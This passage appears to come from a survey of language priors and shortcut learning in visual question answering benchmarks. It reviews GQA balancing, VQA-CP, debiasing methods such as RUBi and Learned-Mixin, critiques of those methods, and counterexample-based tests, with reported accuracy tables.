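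In an invented group of 1,000 questions about apples, the answer is "red" for 800 and another colour for 200. If b is 2, the first comparison reduces "red" to 400 questions, so always answering "red" would be correct for 67% of the remaining 600 questions, down from 80% of the original 1,000. Later comparisons lower this share further. In general, the first comparison limits the most common answer's share to b / (1 + b).

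Hudson and Manning kept the ranking of answers by frequency to preserve real tendencies, so red apples remain more common than green ones. GQA-OOD, a later test, uses this remaining skew to compare accuracy on common and rare answers. The balancing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. Generating questions had taken little effort, so the researchers could discard most of them. After they also removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types, 1.7 million questions remained, less than 8% of the original number.

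### What question-only models still achieve on GQA

The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Two-way" questions include yes/no questions, comparisons and questions that offer two alternatives. Open questions offer no alternatives. MAC is a network designed for multi-step reasoning.

| Who or what answers | All | Two-way | Open | Whether an object is present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer in the broad group | 28.93 | 42.99 | 16.52 | 49.96 |
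| Most common answer in the narrow group | 31.31 | 47.53 | 16.99 | 54.00 |
| Question-only network | 41.07 | 61.90 | 22.69 | 74.33 |
| Similar network with the image | 46.55 | 63.26 | 31.80 | 75.90 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 71.23 | 38.91 | 81.49 |
| People | 89.3 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

The balancing worked well for the patterns it targeted. Guessing the most common answer within a question's narrow group is correct for only 17% of open questions. The question-only network scores 41.07% overall (42.1% in the paper's abstract), less than half the human score.

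On questions about whether an object is present, the question-only network scores 74.33%, twenty points more than always giving the most common answer in the narrow group, and adding the image raises its score by less than two points. Hudson and Manning describe the network's accuracy on two-way questions as not far above chance, which is too generous to the dataset. The network must be using words that the group labels leave out. A question such as "Is there a box inside the plastic bag?" mentions a place as well as an object, and some combinations are much more likely to be true than others. Balancing the answers for boxes as a whole can therefore leave the answers for boxes inside bags unbalanced.

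GQA also has its own regularities that a model can learn. When Hudson and Manning trained MAC on VQA v2 and tested it on GQA, it scored 39.8% with the image, slightly less than the network trained on GQA without images. Part of the latter's score may therefore come from learning GQA's vocabulary and question style.

They also introduced several measures besides accuracy. Consistency tests whether a model that answers one question correctly also correctly answers questions that follow from it. For instance, if it says that an apple is red, it should not call the same apple green. People score 98.4%, MAC 81.59% and the question-only network 68.68%. Plausibility measures whether an answer ever occurs with the object, such as "green" for an apple. The question-only network scores 87.30% on this measure, higher than MAC's 84.48%, so plausible answers are not evidence that a model uses the image.

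### Errors in GQA's answers

When questions are generated from scene graphs, mistakes in the annotations carry over to the answers. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, checked 600 questions from the balanced test data by hand. The table shows how often they found each problem.

| Problem | Share of questions (%) |
| --- | --- |
| A synonym or broader term is also correct | 9.1 |
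| Several different answers are correct | 7.0 |
| The official answer is wrong | 6.7 |
| The question could refer to more than one object | 5.8 |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3 |
| The singular or plural form is also correct | 1.0 |

GQA accepts only one answer per question, whereas VQA v2 has answers from ten people. When Luo and colleagues gave credit for answers with a similar meaning, the score of LXMERT, a vision-language model, rose by 4.5 points on GQA but only 0.8 points on VQA v2. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists in newer tests and models. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, they audited more than 37,000 answers that official scoring had marked wrong, from six models on six datasets, and concluded that such scores reflect wording as well as correctness.

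*CHIRP* (2025) found wrong official answers to nine of 100 sampled GQA questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 14.6% for the error rate. It concludes that two models whose scores differ by less than three points may be equally good. This doesn't quite follow, because both models are scored against the same wrong answers, and random errors would usually narrow the gap between them. Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem, since a model trained on GQA could learn to reproduce them and outscore a model that answers correctly.

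### What resampling, decoys and pairs each control

Resampling evens out the answers within groups that the researchers define. It can directly reduce the skew in answers to open questions, which complementary pairs reduce only weakly, and it needs no new annotation. But it can't correct regularities that the groups don't capture, and a large one remained in GQA's questions about whether objects are present.

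Better decoys control which options appear together. They prevent a program from recognising the correct answer by its wording, or by detecting an object without reading the question. They can't stop a very common answer from being a good guess, and they have no effect on tests without options. They help little with yes/no questions, because the only sensible decoy for "yes" is "no". On VQA v1, the new decoys lowered the score of a program given only the question and options from 58.0% to 54.4%.

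Complementary pairs keep the same question but change the answer, so they work best where the decoys fail. Chao and colleagues gave VQA v1 and v2 the same kinds of new decoys, so comparing the two datasets can show what the pairs add. Scores are percentages on the validation data.

| Questions | Input besides the options | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | question | 54.4 | 48.1 |
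| All | question and image | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Without yes/no | question | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Without yes/no | question and image | 53.7 | 53.8 |

The complementary pairs lowered the question-only score by 6.3 points overall, but by only one point excluding yes/no questions. VQA v2 also has more training data, which probably hides part of the effect. Even so, the difference fits the earlier evidence that pairs mainly remove the priors of yes/no questions.

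Pairs also make it possible to measure pair accuracy, which neither GQA's resampling nor the new decoys allow.

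## Tests with changed answer frequencies and the methods trained for them, 2018–2021

Complementary pairs weaken the link between a question and its usual answer, but the remaining skew in VQA v2 is the same in the training and test data. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that "2" was the answer to 31% of the "how many" questions in the training data of VQA v1, and still 27% in VQA v2. A model that learns to favor "2" therefore gains accuracy on the test data too.

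Agrawal and colleagues made this complaint in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. In response, they redistributed the questions, photographs and answers of VQA v1 and v2 between training and test so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the two. They named these changing-priors splits VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2. They reasoned that a model that can recognise colours should be able to answer "black" in the test even though "white" was the most common answer in training.

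### How VQA-CP divides the questions

The answers to VQA's official test questions are secret, so Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation data of each dataset. A program then divided the pool as follows:

1. It puts all questions with the same opening words and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white".
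2. It assigns the next free group to the test.
3. It lists the words in the openings and answers of the test groups that no training group contains yet. It then assigns to training the free group that covers most of these words.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the test holds about a third of the data, and assigns everything left to training.

The table shows the procedure for six invented groups, ignoring words such as "what" and "is".

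| Question begins | Answer | Questions | Assigned to | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What color is the" | red | 100 | test | first free group |
| "What color are the" | red | 100 | training | covers "color" and "red" |
| "What sport is" | baseball | 100 | test | next free group |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 50 | training | covers "sport" |
| "What color is the" | white | 150 | training | test has its third |
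| "How many" | 2 | 100 | training | test has its third |

Questions that begin "What color is the" now have only the answer "white" in training and only "red" in the test. A model can still learn what red looks like from the questions that begin "What color are the". The third step is meant to make this possible, and it works well on the real data, where 99% of the content words in the VQA-CP v2 test questions also occur in the training questions.

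VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 photographs and 220,000 test questions on 98,000 photographs. The two photograph counts add up to more than VQA contains, so many photographs must appear in both sets with different questions. This fits the aim of changing the answer frequencies while keeping the same kind of photograph.

The procedure also separates many complementary pairs. The two photographs in a pair have different answers, so they belong to different groups. If one group goes to training and the other to the test, the model is tested on a question that appeared in training with a different answer, and it loses a point if it repeats the training answer.

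### How far the existing models fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested existing models on the standard split of VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) use the question to select image regions in two rounds. A Neural Module Network is assembled from small parts to fit the structure of each question. All figures are percentages.

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
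| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| Whole-image model | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| Neural Module Network | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

Giving the most common training answer would score zero on VQA-CP if annotators always agreed, and partial credit lifts it to 8.76%.

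The yes/no scores are the strongest evidence that the models carried the answer frequencies from training into the test. A coin toss gets at least 50% on these questions, but every model that received the photograph scored between 34% and 41%. The models could only have done worse than chance by relying on those frequencies.

SAN leads the question-only network by nine points on both divisions, and MCB's lead grows from 17 points to 20, so the falls don't show that the models ignored the photographs. The falls are also roughly what the odds calculation for the clipart scenes would predict, since the training data contains no sign that the answer frequencies will change. A fall on VQA-CP therefore measures how often learned frequencies outweigh what the model can make out in the picture, and either better vision or weaker priors would reduce it.

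### GVQA

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, Grounded VQA (GVQA), in which no single part can learn the usual answer to a type of question. If the question is "What color is the dog?", one part receives it without its opening words, locates the dog in the photograph and runs about 2,000 detectors for objects and attributes, which might output "dog", "black" and "furry". Another part receives the whole question but predicts only which of 50 clusters, such as colours, the answer belongs to. GVQA then answers "black" because it is the only detected concept that is a colour.

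For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model instead extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether its detectors found any.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, whose attention mechanism it borrows. It also beat SAN by an average of 7.14 points across four other random splits, so the gain was not specific to one split. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 57.99% and SAN 38.35%. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, GVQA scored 22.14% and SAN 21.74%. On the standard split of VQA v2, GVQA scored 48.24%, nearly four points below SAN.

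### Training against a question-only model

Most later researchers kept the network's design and changed its training. Many started from bottom-up top-down attention (UpDn), a network that takes an object detector's description of each region in the photograph and uses the question to weight the regions. UpDn scores 39.74% on VQA-CP v2.

Training adjusts a network to reduce a quantity called the loss. In the simplest case, the loss for one question is −log P(correct answer).

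Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a question-only network to the part of the model that encodes the question as a list of numbers. The two train as opponents. The question-only network learns to answer from those numbers as well as it can, while the encoder learns to produce numbers that make it fail. The full model tries to reduce

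L(question and image) − λ₁ × L(question only) − λ₂ × (H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I))

L is the loss of each network, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. If λ₁ is too large, the encoder removes even the information that "What color" calls for a colour. The last term softens this by allowing a model to predict a blue sky from the question alone, provided that the photograph makes the prediction more certain. This term has the same form as the measure of a good dataset given earlier.

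The method raised SAN's accuracy from 24.96% to 33.29%, but UpDn's only from 39.74% to 41.17%. UpDn's accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell by more than ten on "other" questions.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used a question-only network to change how much each training example counts. Its output passes through σ, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the main model's scores:

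adjusted scores = scores from question and image × σ(scores from question)

The loss depends on the adjusted scores. In the researchers' example, the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a yellow banana. The question-only network also favours "yellow", which raises the probability to 0.94 and cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from this example. For a green banana, the same bias raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more. After training, they discard the question-only network.

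RUBi raised the accuracy of their own network from 38.46% to 47.11%, and that of UpDn from 39.74% to 44.23%. They also tried a much simpler remedy, sampling the training questions so that all answers to a question type came up equally often. That alone raised their network to 42.11%, a gain about two fifths as large as RUBi's.

### Learned-Mixin

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a deliberately naive model that receives only the question's type. They then trained the main model as its partner. If b is the naive model's probability for an answer and p the main model's, the simplest combination is

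combined probability = softmax(log p + log b)

Softmax rescales the results to add up to one, so this amounts to multiplying p by b. As in the earlier odds calculation, b accounts for how common each answer is, leaving p to account for the evidence from the photograph. The test uses only the main model.

In an invented example, the naive model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, while the main model gives them equal probability. The combined loss is 0.11 for a yellow banana and 2.30 for a green one. Learning that bananas are usually yellow would reduce the main model's loss very little, because the naive model already accounts for that.

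In practice, the plain product hardly helped, scoring 39.93% compared with 39.18% for ordinary training. Clark and colleagues explain that a model can sometimes foresee where its partner will be wrong, and then learns to cancel it out. Their Learned-Mixin method therefore lets the main model decide for each question how far to rely on its partner:

combined probability = softmax(log p + g × log b), where g ≥ 0

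This scored 48.69%. However, the model can set g to zero and learn the priors itself, which defeats the purpose. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty, w × H(softmax(g × log b)), which is small only when the naive model's part of the prediction is concentrated on a few answers. With this penalty, the method, called Learned-Mixin +H, reached 52.05%. They had to choose the weight w using test-set results, which they call "an important caveat".

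### Showing the model where people look

While the methods above work on the question, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to teach a model which parts of the photograph matter. They used maps from an earlier experiment in which people were given a question and a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. The maps cover 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the data.

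For each region, their program computes how important it was to people. It also computes α, the sensitivity of the model's score for the correct answer to small changes in that region's features. It then looks for pairs of regions that the model ranks in a different order from people and reduces

sum over misordered pairs of |α(region less important to people) − α(region more important to people)| + λ × usual loss

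HINT raised UpDn's score from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking to the model's attention weights had no benefit (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that this is because attention only selects regions, and later parts of the network may still not use them. On VQA v2, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

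### Training examples with the evidence removed

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, created extra training examples by hiding what the question asks about. Given a photograph of a man in a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?", their method, CSS, might hide the tie and train the model to treat the answer as "not green". In other examples, it blanks out the word "tie" in the question.

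The program chooses what to hide by comparing the names of the detected objects with the nouns in the question and answer. It measures how much each of the closest matches contributes to the model's score for the correct answer, and hides the smallest set that carries more than 65% of the (exponentiated) contributions. It then gives the model only this set. If the model still ranks the correct answer near the top, the program treats the set as containing the evidence for that answer and removes the answer from the list of right answers for the altered photograph.

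Chen and colleagues describe CSS as following the spirit of balanced datasets without the manual work. Its altered photographs provide less information than complementary ones, though, because they mostly teach the model which answers to avoid, whereas a complementary photograph has a definite answer of its own, such as "blue".

CSS raised UpDn only from 39.68% to 41.16%, but it raised Learned-Mixin +H from 52.45% to 58.95%. Chen and colleagues also report that the regions that most influenced the answers became more relevant to the question. They measured relevance by the same word similarity that CSS uses to pick objects, so this is weak independent evidence.

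### Where the gains came from

The table gives percentages on VQA-CP v2, except for the last column, which gives the overall score on VQA v2 after retraining. The RUBi row is for its authors' own network, and the other rows are for UpDn. The Learned-Mixin +H figures come from Chen and colleagues' run.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
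| Question-only opponent | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 61.64 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |

The best score rose by 19 points in two years, but scores on "other" questions hardly changed. Judging from the published scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. Yes/no questions therefore account for 12.3 points of the 19.2-point gain from ordinary training to CSS, number questions for 5.7, and other questions for only 1.2.

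This is suspicious. A model that had learned to look more carefully should have improved at naming objects and colours too.

### Random guesses that match the best scores

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, traced the pattern to the way researchers used VQA-CP. Among questions with the same opening words, answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training, so common answers become rare. Any method that steers a model away from its usual answers will therefore score higher, even if the model makes no better use of the photograph.

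VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They could thus unintentionally tune a method to the inverted answer frequencies. To check that a method had not reduced ordinary accuracy, they retrained the model on VQA v2. But this meant testing a different copy of the model, trained on data with much more even answers, where pushing the model away from common answers has little effect.

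Teney, Kafle and colleagues built several programs to show how much these practices matter:

- *Random* draws each answer as often as it occurred in training for questions with the same opening.
- *Inverted random* draws each answer with a probability proportional to 1 / its training frequency. If training had 90 "yes" and 10 "no", it says "no" 90% of the time.
- *Top answer masked* is an ordinary UpDn model that always discards its first choice and gives its second.
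- *Random images* is UpDn trained on extra copies of the questions, each with a photograph that belongs to another question. A penalty with weight λ discourages it from giving the correct answer to these copies.

They also set aside 8,000 of the training questions to test the same model on data with the answer frequencies it was trained on. The table gives percentages.

| Program | Set-aside questions | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
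| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Inverted random | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| UpDn, ordinary training | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Inverted random uses only the first few words of the question and no image, but scores 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions. These scores are higher than those of every method in Teney, Kafle and colleagues' comparison and within about a point of those of CSS, which that comparison omits. Given the question shares estimated above, a program that used inverted guesses for these two kinds of question and an ordinary UpDn model for the rest would score about 56%, and only CSS scores higher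 in the earlier table.

Masking the top answer is an equally absurd way to answer questions. It nearly doubles UpDn's yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP and improves its overall score, but halves its accuracy on the set-aside questions.

The random-image program most resembles the published methods. It gains 16.6 points on VQA-CP and loses 10.5 on the set-aside questions, but after retraining on VQA v2 the loss appears to be only 2.7 points. The usual check would thus have hidden about three quarters of the damage. (It doesn't hide everything, since the masked model still does badly after retraining.)

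The same problem affects one of the arguments for CSS. Chen and colleagues cite the small gap of 0.96 points between its scores on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 as a sign that CSS reduced language bias. The two scores belong to separately trained copies of the model, and the gap narrowed partly because the VQA v2 score fell.

### Irrelevant regions work as well as relevant ones

HINT's gain was instead attributed to its use of real maps of where people look. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by replacing the maps with nonsense. They trained UpDn with HINT and with a similar method, SCR, which penalises a model when the correct answer depends more on unimportant regions than on important ones. In one version they reversed the maps, so the model learned to rely on what people had ignored. In others they gave each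 region a random importance, which either stayed fixed or changed in every round of training.

| Importance of regions | HINT, VQA-CP v2 (%) | SCR, VQA-CP v2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Without either method, UpDn scored 40.1%. The versions did not differ significantly, and any nonsense version and the proper one were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. The human maps therefore explain none of the gain in accuracy.

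Shrestha and colleagues noticed that all versions lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84% to between 70% and 76%. They suspected that fitting the training data less closely was enough to weaken the priors. To test this, they added a term to the usual loss that rewards the model for giving every possible answer a score of zero:

loss = BCE(predictions, correct answers) + BCE(predictions, 0)

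Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the error of each answer's score separately. The added term contains no information about the image and penalises right and wrong answers alike. A model trained with the term applied to a fixed 1% of the data scored 48.9%.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues noted that the questions with human maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test, so training on them may leak information. Such a leak could explain why random maps work, but it explains less well the 48.2% reached by the zero-score term, which was applied to the whole training set and not only to those questions.

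The human maps did have some effect on where the model looked. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. It was lower with proper maps than with nonsense ones, but still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that HINT also slightly improved accuracy on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%. Shrestha and colleagues saw this gain only when they fine-tuned on the entire training set. When they used only the questions that had maps, as on VQA-CP, accuracy on VQA v2 fell.

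These results concern two methods and one test, and they leave open whether better guidance would help. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that both the training and the tests were too noisy to tell. Many questions involve an object that the detector never passed to the model, so no method could have taught the model to use it. Matching regions by position also marks too many as relevant. In GQA, it marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marks 2.6, so more than half of the supposed evidence is irrelevant.

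### Scoring rare answers without changing the training data

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) objected that VQA-CP's shifts do not reflect real tendencies and lead researchers to design methods for one artificial situation. Their test, GQA-OOD ("out of distribution"), keeps GQA's training data unchanged and scores common and rare answers separately.

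They used GQA's narrow question groups to do this. For each group they computed the entropy of the answers, divided by its maximum for that number of answers, and kept the group if the result was below 0.9. This removes groups in which all answers are about equally common. Within each remaining group, an answer is rare, or part of the "tail", if

number of questions with this answer ≤ 1.2 × average number per answer

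The other answers form the "head". In an invented group of 100 questions about roses, 70 have the answer "red", 15 "pink", 10 "white" and 5 "yellow". The average is 25 questions per answer and the threshold is 30, so "red" is the head and the other three colours are the tail. For violets, "red" would be in the tail. VQA-CP can't distinguish these cases because it groups questions only by their opening words and answers.

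GQA-OOD evaluates a model once and reports separate scores for questions with common answers (the head) and rare answers (the tail). A model that avoids common answers will therefore score higher on the tail but lower on the head. GQA-OOD also has a validation set of 51,045 questions with the same kind of shift as the 2,796-question test set, so researchers don't need to tune on the test set.

To check that tail accuracy detects reliance on priors, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on GQA's balanced data and on its full, more skewed data. The skewed data lowered overall accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.8%. Tail accuracy fell more, from 33.8% to 29.5% for answers with at most half the average count, and from 24.6% to 18.3% under the strictest definition of rare. They then tested seven VQA models and three bias-reduction methods, and concluded that all fail on questions about infrequent concepts.

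Wrong labels can also lower a model's accuracy on the tail. They tend to collect there because a mistake about a common answer usually produces a rare one. If 900 of 1,000 apples are red and annotators give 5% of the red ones another colour, the tail contains 100 apples that really have another colour and 45 that don't. Nearly a third of the tail's labels are then wrong, although annotators mislabelled only 4.5% of all the apples. This matters in practice because GQA has known errors. Some rare answers may also be harder to recognise.

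### What remains of the case for changed frequencies

VQA-CP remains valid as a diagnosis of ordinary models. Nobody had tuned these models for VQA-CP, so settings chosen on the test set cannot explain why they scored below chance on yes/no questions. The criticism applies to the methods that followed and to the use of overall VQA-CP accuracy to measure their success.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful under stricter rules. They recommend also testing the same trained model on set-aside training questions and concentrating on "other" questions, where inverted guesses score almost nothing. When they trained only on "other" questions, the random-image method raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered it by 2.25 points on the set-aside questions. Unshuffling, which looks for patterns that hold across differently composed parts of the training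 data, gained 4.73 points on the test and lost 0.76 on the set-aside questions. It works best on VQA-CP when the training data is divided by the questions' opening words, so some of its gain may come from knowledge of how the test was made. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of slightly different examples with different answers, gained 1.40 points on the test and 1.36 on the set-aside questions. Improvement on both is better evidence of a real advance than a much larger gain on VQA-CP alone.

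A test with changed answer frequencies shows only whether a model relies on the regularity that the researchers changed. VQA-CP changes the link between a question's opening words and its answer, but a model may rely on other links, such as those between objects in the photograph and the answer. Teney, Kafle and colleagues therefore also recommend tests that change the image or the question and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

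Complementary pairs are such a test, and the trick programs fail it. The "inverted random" program guesses separately for each photograph, so on average it gets both answers right in at most 25% of yes/no pairs. A model that always swaps "yes" and "no" gets both answers right only when it would have got both wrong without the swap.

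## Shortcuts that survive balancing, and whether balancing can work in principle, 2019–2022

Suppose that a dataset contains the question "Is the man wearing a helmet?" for 200 photographs, and that "yes" is correct for exactly half of them. A question-only model then scores 50%. But cyclists wear helmets more often than pedestrians do, and the photographs reflect this (the numbers are invented):

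| | Helmet | No helmet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle in the picture | 80 | 20 |
| No bicycle | 20 | 80 |

A model that answers "yes" whenever the picture contains a bicycle is right 80% of the time. Its answer changes with the image but does not depend on whether there is a helmet.

Complementary pairs expose this shortcut only if both photographs have a bicycle or neither does. The model gets one answer wrong when a helmeted cyclist is paired with a bareheaded cyclist, but gets both right when he is paired with a bareheaded pedestrian. However the helmeted and bareheaded men are paired, the model gets both answers right in 60 to 80 of the 100 pairs, compared with 25 for a coin toss. The entropy difference H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I) doesn't reveal the problem either, because it depends on whether the image determines the answer, not on which object a model uses.

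### Rules that join words and objects

Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, looked for such rules in the behaviour of one trained model. For each validation question, they recorded the words in the question, the part of the image the model attended to and the answer it gave. For example, when a question contained "what", "time" and "day" and the model attended to bright sky, it tended to answer "afternoon".

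Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training data of VQA v2 instead, so their rules don't depend on any particular VQA model. Their program works in four steps:

1. It lists the words in each question, the objects that a detector finds in the photograph, and the answer. The lists draw on about 13,000 words, 1,600 kinds of object and 3,000 answers.
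2. It finds all combinations that occur in at least about eight training examples.
3. It turns each combination that includes an answer into a rule, which gives that answer whenever the other items are present. The rule's confidence is the share of matching examples for which the answer is correct.
4. It discards rules with a confidence below 30% and keeps only the best answer for each set of words and objects. It also drops a rule if a shorter version with the same answer has higher confidence.

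About 1.12 million rules remain. Some 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects and about a million use both. Mixed rules are the most numerous because there are more ways to combine two kinds of item. They are also better predictors, since the most confident rule that matches an example is mixed 92% of the time.

One rule gives the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It is correct for 98% of the 667 training examples and 99% of the 291 validation examples that it matches. A person might well reason the same way, but the rule ignores word order and object positions, so it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the photograph shows a racket in front of a soccer field.

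### The counterexample test

Dancette and colleagues used these rules to divide the VQA v2 validation questions into three groups. For 63,298 questions, every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and these form the VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE) test set. For another 147,681, the "easy" questions, at least one matching rule gives the right answer. The remaining 3,375 match no rule.

Unlike VQA-CP, this test doesn't require retraining models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is a program that answers by a vote among the matching rules, weighted by their confidence. ViLBERT is a network trained on a large collection of captioned images and then on VQA v2. The last five rows show UpDn with methods meant to reduce its reliance on priors.

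| Model | All | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mined rules | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 | 22.64 |
| Question-only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 | 15.95 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 | |
| RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
| Zero-score term | 62.96 | 33.26 | 76.18 | 48.50 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
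| Learned-Mixin +H with CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| Random images | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |

The five methods raise UpDn's score on VQA-CP by 4 to 19 points but change its score on the counterexamples by at most 1.7 points, and two of them lower it. CSS gains less than half a point on the counterexamples and loses almost 15 on the easy questions. This fits the explanation in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that such methods benefit from VQA-CP's inverted answer frequencies, which VQA v2 doesn't have.

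The test also distinguishes between two ordinary models. BLOCK, which combines question and image in a more elaborate way, scores 0.4 points higher than UpDn overall but a point lower on the counterexamples, so its lead comes entirely from questions that a simple rule could answer.

The 43-point gap between UpDn's easy and counterexample scores does not measure how much it relies on shortcuts. Most yes/no questions fall into the easy group, while most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are counterexamples and have many more possible answers. The counterexamples also include mistakes in the data, because a good rule fails when the official answer is wrong or when the detector mislabels a scooter as a skateboard. Dancette and colleagues checked counterexamples by hand and found that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous labels. When they replaced the detector's output with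 COCO's human-made object labels, UpDn scored 37.77% on the counterexamples, still far below its score on the easy questions.

The models' wrong answers are better evidence. One rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "sport" and "this" and the photograph contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation examples and is wrong on four of them. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" on all 31, including those four. The question-only model never did and mostly answered "baseball". Dancette and colleagues searched more than a million rules for those that agreed best with the models, so such cases show that models can behave like a rule that combines question words and image content, but not how often they do.

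### Nine shortcuts tested separately

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a test called VQA-VS that treats different kinds of shortcut separately. They pooled the training and validation data of VQA v2 and divided it at random. Then they grouped the test questions in nine ways, for example by opening words, by a keyword or by an object in the photograph. To choose the keyword w for a question with answer a, they took the word with the highest value of

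log [f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K)]

where f counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of examples. The value is high when a word and an answer occur together more often than they would by chance. Si and colleagues chose objects in the same way. From the groups with uneven answers, they kept only the questions with rare answers, using the thresholds of GQA-OOD. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the nine resulting tests and on the ordinary one.

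| Groups share | UpDn | UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H | LXMERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening words | 32.43 | 33.36 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 | 51.95 |
| Object | 33.39 | 33.72 | 37.69 |
| Opening words and object | 46.45 | 46.15 | 53.54 |
| Keyword and object | 54.29 | 51.14 | 62.46 |
| Opening words, keyword and object | 56.92 | 54.97 | 67.44 |
| Ordinary test | 65.20 | 56.89 | 72.21 |

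Si and colleagues found that every model they tried scored lower on all nine tests than on the ordinary one, and concluded that the models had learned all nine shortcuts. The scores can't prove this, because rare answers may be harder to recognise and are more often mislabelled. The tests also overlap, with about 79% of the questions in the opening-words test appearing in the object test too, so a low score on the object test may partly reflect the language prior.

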